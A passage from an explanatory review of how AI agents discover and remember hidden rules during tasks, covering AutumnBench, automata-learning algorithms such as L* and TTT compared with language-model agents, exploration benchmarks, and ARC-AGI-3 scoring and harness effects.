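In change detection, one rule changes while the agent is acting. The agent has to identify the first step at which it sees something the old rules did not allow. For example, a second pull on the lever might lock the door again, and the agent would discover this when a push failed. Naming the correct step or the one before it earns 1 point, naming any earlier step earns nothing, and naming a later step earns part of a point. An agent that names step 40 when the answer is step 20 gets about 0.71.

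In planning, the agent receives a picture of how part of the grid should look, such as with a door open, and has to make the world match it without resetting.

Warrier and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and 517 people recruited online. Each model had one run per problem. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results. On a pass-or-fail task, the human score is a pass if about five of the 20 people pass. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because online participants vary in how hard they try, but the resulting human score of 90.2% is not the average participant's.

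| Agent | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tested later) | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Random choices | – | 16.7% | 39.9% |

The best 2025 model, o3, scored 27.5% overall. In masked-frame prediction, some models did little better than guessing. In planning, all five did worse than the random agent, although that agent had up to 1,000 steps for each attempt.

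A perfect world model wouldn't guarantee a high score either. The researchers also tested a program that had an exact simulator of every world, and it did worse than the aggregate human on all three types of task. Its planner searched only ten steps ahead, and in worlds that involve chance, even an exact simulator can't predict with certainty what will happen. Scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. On a subset of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet's average score ranged from 6% to 26% across four versions of the prompt.

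The large human lead was measured against models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, raised the best overall model score to 39.9% under the same conditions, and models have improved greatly since. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games called ARC-AGI-3, lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The latest models may also do far better on AutumnBench.

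### How people and models explored

People reset every AutumnBench world at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds, though o3 reset all but three. People also tended to repeat after a reset much of what they had done just before it. Warrier and colleagues measured this by comparing the actions before and after each reset and finding the longest series that appeared in the same order in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Repeating a run with one change is a good way to isolate a cause, as when an agent at the door waits instead of pulling the lever.

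An agent can also learn by doing nothing, because it then sees what changes without its input. Resets and no-ops made up about 25% of the distinct actions that people tried, but less than 7% of those that each model tried. In one log, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue cell move, and concluded that each key moved it in a particular direction. Its notes on this phase don't mention any no-ops, and in the recording that followed, the cell moved without any key being pressed.

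Claude 4 Sonnet noted this in writing, but Warrier and colleagues report that the models often identified an observation as contradicting their rules and still used the old rules in their answers, most commonly in masked-frame prediction. An agent that does this gains little from further evidence, however well it explores.

It is unclear how much of the human lead comes from better exploration. Of the five 2025 models, o3 had the highest score but repeated itself least after resets. Warrier and colleagues also counted how many of each world's rules an agent triggered while exploring. People triggered 92.5% on average and Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5%, a much smaller gap than in their scores. Still, each model tended to score higher in worlds where it triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. The researchers note that only an experiment that changes how agents explore could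 establish a causal link.

### Comparing the tests

The either-or questions of Richens and colleagues are a behavioural test as well, since they use only the agent's choices.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step accuracy | The system predicts typical steps well | That it predicts the rare steps that depend on hidden parts of the state |
| Task reward | The agent can reach this goal in this environment | That it used a model rather than a memorised solution or luck |
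| Compression and distinction | The system treats histories according to the state they lead to | Anything about an environment whose rules the tester doesn't know; whether errors come from a bad map or a lost position |
| Detours | The system can recover when something takes it off its usual path | Which part of its knowledge is wrong when it fails |
| Adversarial sequences | The system sometimes breaks the rules, if the search finds a failure | That it always follows them, if the search finds none |
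| Inductive bias probe | The system tends to learn new tasks in terms of a given state | That it can predict how the state changes; that it lacks information about the state, if it scores badly |
| Either-or choices | The agent's choices contain accurate transition probabilities | Where the information is, or whether the agent plans with it |
| WorldTest | The agent learned enough from its own exploration to answer several types of question | Whether a low score comes from poor exploration, a poor model or poor use of a good one |

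## How well do agents work out unknown rules by experimenting?

Researchers can tell whether an agent explores poorly or misreads good evidence only if they know how well an ideal experimenter would do in the same environment. They know this for small hidden machines, because classical algorithms provably identify every one of them. In June 2026, researchers compared language-model agents with these algorithms, and the agents fell far behind on all but the smaller machines. Later models do well on many puzzles with hidden rules, but finding the rules still takes them more effort than applying them.

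### Choosing an experiment

One can treat learning during a task as identifying the correct rule. The agent considers a set of possible rules, drops those that contradict its history, and chooses actions whose results would distinguish between the remaining ones.

In the lever-and-door example, five rules explained why the door opened after "push, walk, pull, walk, push". If the agent waits instead of pulling, three of the rules predict an open door and two predict a closed one. If the rules are equally likely, the result gives 0.97 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. This run and the one without the first push together give 1.92 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one rule out of five. The two runs can't distinguish "the second push" from "the fifth action", because both rules predict the same results in each run.

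But information is only useful if it can improve a later choice. The value of information is the gain an agent can expect from seeing a result before it decides, minus the effort of getting it. Suppose the agent has to open the door n times, with free resets, and is choosing between the five-action run that worked and the four-action run without the first push. The shorter run works under two of the five rules, so trying it once saves n actions with probability 0.4 and wastes four with probability 0.6. The expected saving is 0.4n − 2.4 actions, so the experiment is worthwhile only if the agent has to open the door more than six times.

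People often choose experiments badly. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 is told "yes", but that triple also fits the true rule, which is any increasing numbers. Trying 3-4-9 would expose the mistake, because it fits the true rule but not the suspected one.

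*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models on a version of this task with various rules and 45 turns. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, only about one in eight of its tests did not fit its current guess, and it found 41% of the rules. A prompt to keep track of both the rule and its opposite raised its success to 60%. Across the six reasoning models, two prompts of this kind raised average success from 42% to 56%. Tests that fit the guess are sometimes necessary, because if the true rule is narrower than the guess, only such a test can refute the guess. Most of the rules in this study were broad, which made these tests unusually unhelpful.

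### How L* identifies a hidden machine

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that chooses such experiments systematically. It learns a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a string of letters and accepts or rejects it. The letters are like actions, and the learner observes only the verdict, not the automaton's state.

L* uses two of the types of question that *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes. A membership query asks whether the hidden machine accepts a particular string. In an environment with a reset, an agent can do this by starting again, taking a series of actions and observing the result. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine. The answer is either that the proposal is correct or a counterexample, which is a string on which the proposed and hidden machines give different results.

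The algorithm records the answers in a table. Each row is a string, each column is a suffix to add to it, and each entry shows whether the machine accepts the combined string. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states. *Learning Automata* (2024) gives the two conditions the table must meet before L* proposes a machine. It must be closed, meaning that adding any letter to a string that stands for a state produces a string whose row matches that of a string already standing for a state. It must also be consistent, meaning that if two strings have the same row, their rows still match after the same letter is added to both.

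Suppose the hidden machine accepts strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three. L* begins with the empty string, ε, as its only row and column. The machine accepts ε and "b" but rejects "a", so "a" must lead to a second state. It also rejects "aa" and "ab", so they look the same as "a". The table is now closed and consistent, and L* proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings with no a's. The string "aaa" is a counterexample, because the hidden machine accepts it.

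L* adds "aaa" and its prefixes to the strings that stand for states. The machine rejects both "a" and "aa", so they have the same row, but adding another "a" to each gives "aa", which it rejects, and "aaa", which it accepts. This makes the table inconsistent, and L* fixes it by adding the suffix "a" as a column.

| String | Accepted? | Accepted after adding "a"? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no | 0 |
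| a | no | no | 1 |
| aa | no | yes | 2 |
| aaa | yes | no | 0 |

The new column distinguishes the third state from the other two. Adding a "b" to any of these strings leaves its row unchanged, so L* proposes a machine with three states, which is correct. The run takes two equivalence queries and the verdicts on 14 strings. In the lever-and-door environment, "push" would work like the suffix "a", because it distinguishes a latched door from an unlatched one that looks the same.

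Few real environments can answer an equivalence query, so engineers who use these algorithms on software run a large set of test sequences instead. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that the resulting model is guaranteed to match the system only on the sequences tried.

*The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) reduced how much the learner has to store. In the example, if the counterexample were "aaa" followed by 97 b's, L* would add all 100 non-empty prefixes to its table. TTT would use binary search to find the one useful suffix in about seven queries, and discard the rest. For a machine with n states and k letters, and counterexamples of up to m letters, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to kn²m for L* and kn² + n log m for TTT.

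### Language models against the classical algorithms

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same task, using 80 randomly generated machines over the letters a and b, 20 in each of four size groups from 2–3 to 8–9 states. The models could make membership and equivalence queries. For each machine, the combined limit was twice the number of queries that L* or TTT needed, whichever needed fewer. A run succeeded if the model proposed the correct machine within this limit.

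The L* and TTT algorithms identified every machine. On machines with 4–5 states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some steps, in 15%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B never identified a machine with four or more states. On machines with 8–9 states, no language model succeeded in more than 25% of runs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at that size, it used about 45.8% more queries than TTT, averaged over at most five runs.

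A larger query budget helped DeepSeek V4 Pro much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Menaged and colleagues counted only runs that used no more queries than the better classical algorithm, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in none. When they doubled that limit, it succeeded in 55%.

To find out why runs failed, the researchers gave each model's recorded answers to three older algorithms that infer a machine from fixed data. They attributed a failure to the model's choice of queries if none of the algorithms could find the correct machine, and to its inference if at least one could. All six models failed in both ways. Poor queries accounted for most of the weaker models' failures and a smaller share of the stronger models'.

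This division is only approximate. Many machines can fit the same set of answers, and the older algorithms choose between them partly by merging states wherever the data allow. These algorithms may therefore find the right machine even when the data do not strictly determine it. A model that chose a different machine would count as reasoning badly, even if its machine fitted every answer.

The models queried strings they had already tried and proposed machines that earlier answers had ruled out, which is a more direct sign of poor reasoning. After about 60 queries, even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most consistent model, wasted about a fifth of its queries this way. L* and TTT waste none by this measure.

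The models also relied more on equivalence queries. For a machine that accepts any string containing a "b", Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed a machine that accepts nothing, then one that accepts everything, and then the right one. It needed three queries, compared with six for L* and nine for TTT. This strategy is sensible when asking for a counterexample counts no more than asking for one verdict, but it would not work in an environment that cannot check a complete hypothesis.

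Two features of the setup probably lowered the scores. Menaged and colleagues deleted each model's reasoning after every query and kept only the queries, answers and proposed machines. A model that had made a plan therefore had to reconstruct it at the next step. The models also had no tools besides the two queries. An agent that could run code might have implemented L* and followed it.

### Newer models and other hidden rules

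Other tests from 2026 suggest that finding the rules remains harder for strong models than applying them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games that hide both their rules and their goals. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Between May and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers gave Gemini the rules and the goal but no strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments. At least one person won each game on the first attempt, but many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes its hypotheses as programs, reports wins in all 21 of the public games.

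*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths are valid. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to human players. With extended reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 on the first five levels of eight games without the rules and 97.8 when given them. It scored 63.6 when given general advice of the same length instead, so almost all of the gain came from the rules. Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 when given the rules, which suggests it would have failed most of the puzzles even if it had worked out the rules itself.

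Tools also made a large difference. On a private set of 17 games, with full reasoning, Opus 5 scored 30.6 in a harness that could not run programs and 68.1 in one that could. The second harness differed in other ways too, but most of the levels Opus 5 completed in it involved a program that searched for or generated solutions.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose how much evidence to gather. The agent has to pick the best of four responses to each case, in settings such as finance or cybersecurity, and can test invented cases to find out which details matter. Partway through, the rule that determines the best response changes without warning. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. The average score of the eight models rose by 9.4 points when earlier scored cases stayed in view, so that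 evidence built up without any effort from the agent, and by 6.2 points when the rule stayed fixed. Agents that ran more experiments did not always score higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested 113 different cases on average and scored 52.9, while Gemini tested 88.

Agents' choice of experiments helps explain this. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), weaker models sometimes changed several things at once and so could not tell which one mattered. In a game about a king's food preferences, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, while Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next. The best human players had a higher peak score than Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 vs. 80.1) but averaged less across all attempts (53.5 vs. 61.0). These players tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less.

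Agents can also ignore useful evidence they find by chance. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions to command-line benchmark tasks in the agents' environments. The agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%.

### Seeking out surprises

In most environments an agent cannot list every possible rule and calculate which experiment would best separate them. A cheaper method is to look for transitions that the current hypotheses predict badly. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system that alternates between this and revising the hypotheses. It has three parts:

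- The "Statistician", a language model, reads a state s, an action a and a list of hypotheses H in plain English, and gives a probability P(s′ | s, a, H) for the next state.
- The "Scientist", also a language model, proposes changes to the hypotheses. The system adds up the log-probabilities that the Statistician gives to recent transitions under the old and new lists. It always accepts a list that raises the total, and accepts one that lowers it by d with probability e^(−d). A list that is worse by 1 therefore survives 37% of the time, which helps the search escape from a mediocre explanation.
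- The "Experimenter", a small network, learns by reinforcement learning to collect transitions. Its reward is −log P(s′ | s, a, H), which is high when the result is surprising.

Levy and colleagues tested the system in a text game where water turns seeds into plants, one plant feeds a small animal and two feed a large one. Both language models were copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows how often the Statistician's three most probable valid options included the correct result.

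| Source of the evidence | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no hypotheses) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Reward for surprise | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Reward for learning progress | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Scripted lessons, from easy to hard | 85% | 60% | 54% |

Seeking surprises worked much better than acting at random, but worse than following a script written by someone who knew the rules. On the easy case of picking up a single object, accuracy fell from 100% without hypotheses to 67% with the surprise-seeking agent.

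A known weakness of rewarding surprise is the "noisy TV problem". An agent that finds a screen of random static can keep watching it forever, because the next image is always surprising even though there is nothing to learn. Rewarding learning progress should prevent this, because the reward is the change in a transition's log-probability when the hypotheses change, and that stays near zero for pure noise. In this experiment, however, the agent rewarded for progress spent most of its time moving between objects. The game has no randomness, so it could not show the advantage of rewarding progress. The game also favoured the reward for surprise, because the most complex events had the longest descriptions and were naturally the hardest for a language model to predict.

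The hypotheses did not transfer well. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the observations, accuracy on all three kinds of growth fell to zero. The Scientist had often copied examples from the game into its hypotheses instead of stating a general rule. A stronger model might write better hypotheses. A Statistician that the researchers had trained on the collected transitions was perfect in the original game and still scored 7%, 21% and 67% after the change. The method also needs far more practice than an agent can usually get in the middle of a task, since the Experimenter took 1.44 million steps (3,600 in each of 400 rounds).

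### Training agents to explore

An alternative is to train the agent beforehand to explore any new environment. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in an environment without a task and measured how much of a prepared list of places, objects and possible interactions they discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average across three text environments, and the small open model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. Qwen3-4B's share fell to 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks.

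Ye and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of training, using one exploration run for every five task runs and rewarding the exploration runs for coverage. Average task success was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. When the agent could also explore before it received its task and write a summary of its findings, success rose to 79.5%. The agent trained only on tasks did slightly worse when given the same opportunity, succeeding 73.5% of the time. Coverage is a limited measure, because an agent can find every object without working out what causes what. But the training also changed how agents responded to failure, and the share of repeated actions in failed runs fell from 63.4% to 24.9%.

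Ning and colleagues got some improvement without rewarding exploration. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 puzzle games with hidden rules, mainly rewarding it for completing levels. On private games with new rules, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it completed 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points across four outside tests of discovery, including the one by Jhaveri and colleagues, though the gain on that test could have been chance. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve.

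These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that rewarding only success narrows exploration. A likely explanation is that the puzzle games had different rules, so the model could not earn much reward by repeating a routine from another game. Ning and colleagues also tried giving extra credit to attempts that proposed a hypothesis that survived to the end of a successful game. This worked no better than crediting every step equally, perhaps because a wrong hypothesis can survive if none of the agent's actions test it.

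## Where does an agent keep what it learns during a task?

Menaged and colleagues deleted their models' reasoning after every query, so the models had to keep rebuilding their plans. All language-model agents face some version of this problem, because what they learn during a task has to reach the next step through the prompt or through files. Yamin and colleagues' theorem on memory does not specify what form that memory should take. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, the same model scored 62.7% in September 2026 when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning.

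### What each kind of memory loses

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the information in an agent's prompt "accessed" and the information it can reach only through tools "accessible". The paper also describes a trade-off in which an agent that saves less can find what it needs more easily, but may discard a detail that matters much later.

| Kind of memory | What reaches the next step | What the agent loses |
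|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Past observations and actions, as far as they fit in the prompt | The oldest steps once the prompt is full, and the thinking behind all of them |
| Retained reasoning | The model's private reasoning from earlier steps, alongside the history | Older parts once the prompt is full; outsiders often cannot read any of it |
| Compaction | A summary that replaces older parts of the conversation | Details that did not seem important at the time |
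| Chosen notes | Whatever the model decides to write down | Everything else, often including the evidence for the notes |
| Searchable log | A complete record in a file outside the prompt | No events, but the agent has to know what to look for |

In the lever-and-door environment, an agent might get through with "push, walk, pull, walk, push" and note that the lever opens the door. The note leaves out the failed first push. If the agent kept only the note and the lever does nothing in a fresh copy of the rooms, it has no reason to suspect that the lever works only after a failed push. With the full record, it could go back and find that this rule also fits what happened.

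### The games and their scoring

The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unlike existing games and each other. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent that forgets those mechanics has to learn them again. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of ten people completed every level on their first encounter with it.

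The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions the agent needs. Thinking and tool calls are free. For each completed level,

S = min((h / a)², 1.15),

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is a human baseline. To get the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the upper median, for example the third of five. The equation in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, but the official scorecards apply it afterwards, as *OPINE-World* (2026) documents.

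If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 100%. If the agent spends 10 more actions rediscovering a rule it has forgotten, its score falls to (20/30)², or 44%. An agent that takes 100 actions scores 4%.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. In a game with six levels, the last one makes up 6/21 of the total. If the agent matches the baseline on the first five levels and scores 44% on the sixth, its score is 84%. If it never completes the sixth, it can get at most 15/21, or 71%, however fast it was on the others. RHAE is the average over all games.

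Scores also depend on which games the agent plays. Anyone can study the 25 public games, which are easier by design. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing models through their developers' interfaces and another 55 for its competition. It never reports public scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), ARC Prize changed the scoring and replaced the versions of fifteen games on 14 April 2026, so public scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

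### Early scores and 160 replays

At launch in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The models had no tools, but the harness carried each reply over to the next turn, so a model could keep notes in its replies.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 of their replays on the public games, as it describes in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Three failures recurred:

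- **A correct observation without a correct rule.** This was the most common failure. In one game, Opus noticed that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined these facts into a plan to aim the container and then pour.
- **The wrong familiar game.** The models mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and others, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense only there.
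- **A win without understanding.** Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of this theory into the second level, where the theory failed, and never recovered.

When the two models failed, Opus tended to commit to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then moved on to others. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

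Better memory might have helped GPT-5.5 remember the mirroring, but it would not have helped Opus with the teleporting click, because Opus retained that theory when it should have dropped it.

### Two settings

Scores rose quickly over the summer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the semi-private games around the start of June, as ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around then, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to explicitly invite notes, so earlier and later scores may not be strictly comparable. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

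OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 suspiciously low, because the model had finished much longer games elsewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short accompanying notes, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 actions.

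OpenAI built a harness that retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The scores are for both changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

The 38.3% score comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% from the harder semi-private ones, although The Decoder described the first as beating the second. The Decoder also quoted François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, as acknowledging that letting developers use different settings raises "a potential parity issue". He considered this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

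### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. Its Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The table shows semi-private scores. Those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and the others from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results as of early December.

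| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best Standard score, 81.2%.

In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did much better when it reasoned more before each action, but with the adapter the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. We would expect this if the Standard harness makes the model work out the game again every turn, since thinking harder each time would make it more likely to succeed. The Standard runs also cost less at max effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090), because the model needed fewer actions.

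Preserved reasoning cannot explain the whole gain, though. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If the model produced no private reasoning at that setting, most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

ARC Prize also read what GPT-6 Astra wrote as it played. The model expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. When notes are an agent's only memory, such a shorthand lets it fit more into them. In ARC Prize's earlier audit, by contrast, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into the wrong rule and GPT-5.5 hardly compressed them at all. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

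### A log that the agent can search

Fox and colleagues built PRO-LONG to avoid choosing what to save. It gives a coding agent a log file where the harness records every action, the resulting board, the score and a summary of the agent's plan. The agent searches the file with ordinary commands or its own code. The log for one game can exceed 320,000 lines, but the agent reads only a small part at a time.

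The baseline for PRO-LONG was the same coding agent without the log. This agent could still save notes and boards in its own files. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Across the three models tested, the gain was between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points.

The log was of little use to an agent that could only read it. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the log and added tools one step at a time:

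| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for text | 27.2% |
| Also running Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference, but the table does not show how much of that difference came from better memory retrieval, because an agent can also use Python to analyse a board or search for a route.

In one test of memory, the researchers deleted the agent's own files after every call. The score fell by about four points without the log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with it. In another, they made the harness compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 244,000. The agent without the log got worse, while the agent with it scored 44.3%, within the normal variation between runs. The quality of notes and summaries therefore matters much less when the agent has a complete log.

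The log helped little in games where the current board reveals most of the rules. It helped more in a game where the agent steers two blocks through a maze at once. PRO-LONG scored 100% in all five runs of that game, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The agent had written a program encoding the game's rules and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. Some harnesses, such as Schema, require the agent to write such a program, but PRO-LONG does not.

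Fox and colleagues also tested memory across attempts in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is final. Each attempt's score is the share of human players who go on to win from a similar point. The log helped only modestly in the first attempt. After five attempts in the same dungeon, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% when it kept the log between attempts, and 13.5% without a log.

### When an old rule no longer holds

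An agent cannot tell from a complete record alone which of its conclusions will still apply later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied this by tracking every script and note the agents wrote in seven runs through the public games with a harness based on PRO-LONG.

The agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a new level. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of these calls were to scripts from an earlier level. The scripts often hard-coded details such as the board size, so they stopped working when the level changed. The agents usually rewrote what they needed, keeping the general rules and replacing the details. This was safe because they could always recover the evidence from the log.

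The agents never deleted anything from their notes. In one game, an agent first noted that its character occupied two cells, then "corrected" this to one, and 80 actions later went back to two. All three claims stayed in the file, and the agent marked none of them as withdrawn. Whenever notes conflicted, the agent had to use the log to work out which was right.

An earlier version of the system, which had only written summaries, could not do that. When it condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106, it listed a guess about a limit on moves under "confirmed mechanics" and treated the guess as fact from then on.

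The worst errors came from facts that were true on one level and false on the next. In the game with two blocks, the key that brings them together on level 4 pushes them apart on level 5, and the direction reverses again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into level 5. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that the direction was an input to set on each level, and on level 6 it found the right one within a few actions. In the third, it only changed the stored value and made the same mistake again on level 6. That run still scored 99.95% over all the games, the highest of the seven runs, so a strong model can make a few such errors and still score well.

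### Model, memory or benchmark?

OpenAI interprets the gap between harnesses to mean that the low scores reflected the settings as much as the models. It trains its models to draw on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a system nobody uses. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, so GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules itself to score 99.9% with it.

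TNW takes the opposite view and credits the 99.9% to an assembled system rather than to a model. It notes that many outlets, including TNW itself, set this score beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable scores, both from the Standard harness, are 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize uses a common minimal harness because a custom one can contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

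That objection is much weaker against the adapter, which only manages memory. But memory alone does not produce high scores. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra, with much the same help, scored over 98% on the harder semi-private ones. In Wu and colleagues' runs, Opus 5 scored between 96.87% and 99.95%, while the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, with the same kind of log, scored between 6.78% and 8.39%. The runs differed in their prompts and limits, but hardly enough to explain a gap that size. Weaker models work out less, so they have less to accumulate even with good memory.

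The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down. GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score with the adapter but trails Claude Fable 5.2 by almost 11 points when each has only its notes. Deciding well what to write down matters when an agent has to hand work to another model or a person, because neither can read its preserved reasoning.

Comparing scores on the public games with scores on the semi-private games exaggerates how much a harness helps. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system, which adds persistent memory and a supervisor, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is from the public games, but the 30% matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games.

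The competition allowed only systems that run offline, which ruled out the leading models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and Fox and colleagues took first prize for papers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the leaderboard visible to competitors during the contest. This entry runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card and learns each game only through its context and files. The files record confirmed rules and reusable scripts. They also list hypotheses the agent has ruled out, which should keep it from trying the same failed idea twice.

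Several models now have near-perfect adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark can no longer be used to tell which of them learns unfamiliar rules best under those conditions. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027. It also cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which gives an unusually large advantage to an agent with a good memory. Repeating a logged action in the same state would produce the same result. A website can change overnight, so an agent that relies on an accurate log from yesterday may still make the wrong prediction.

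## What is gained when the agent writes its model as a program?

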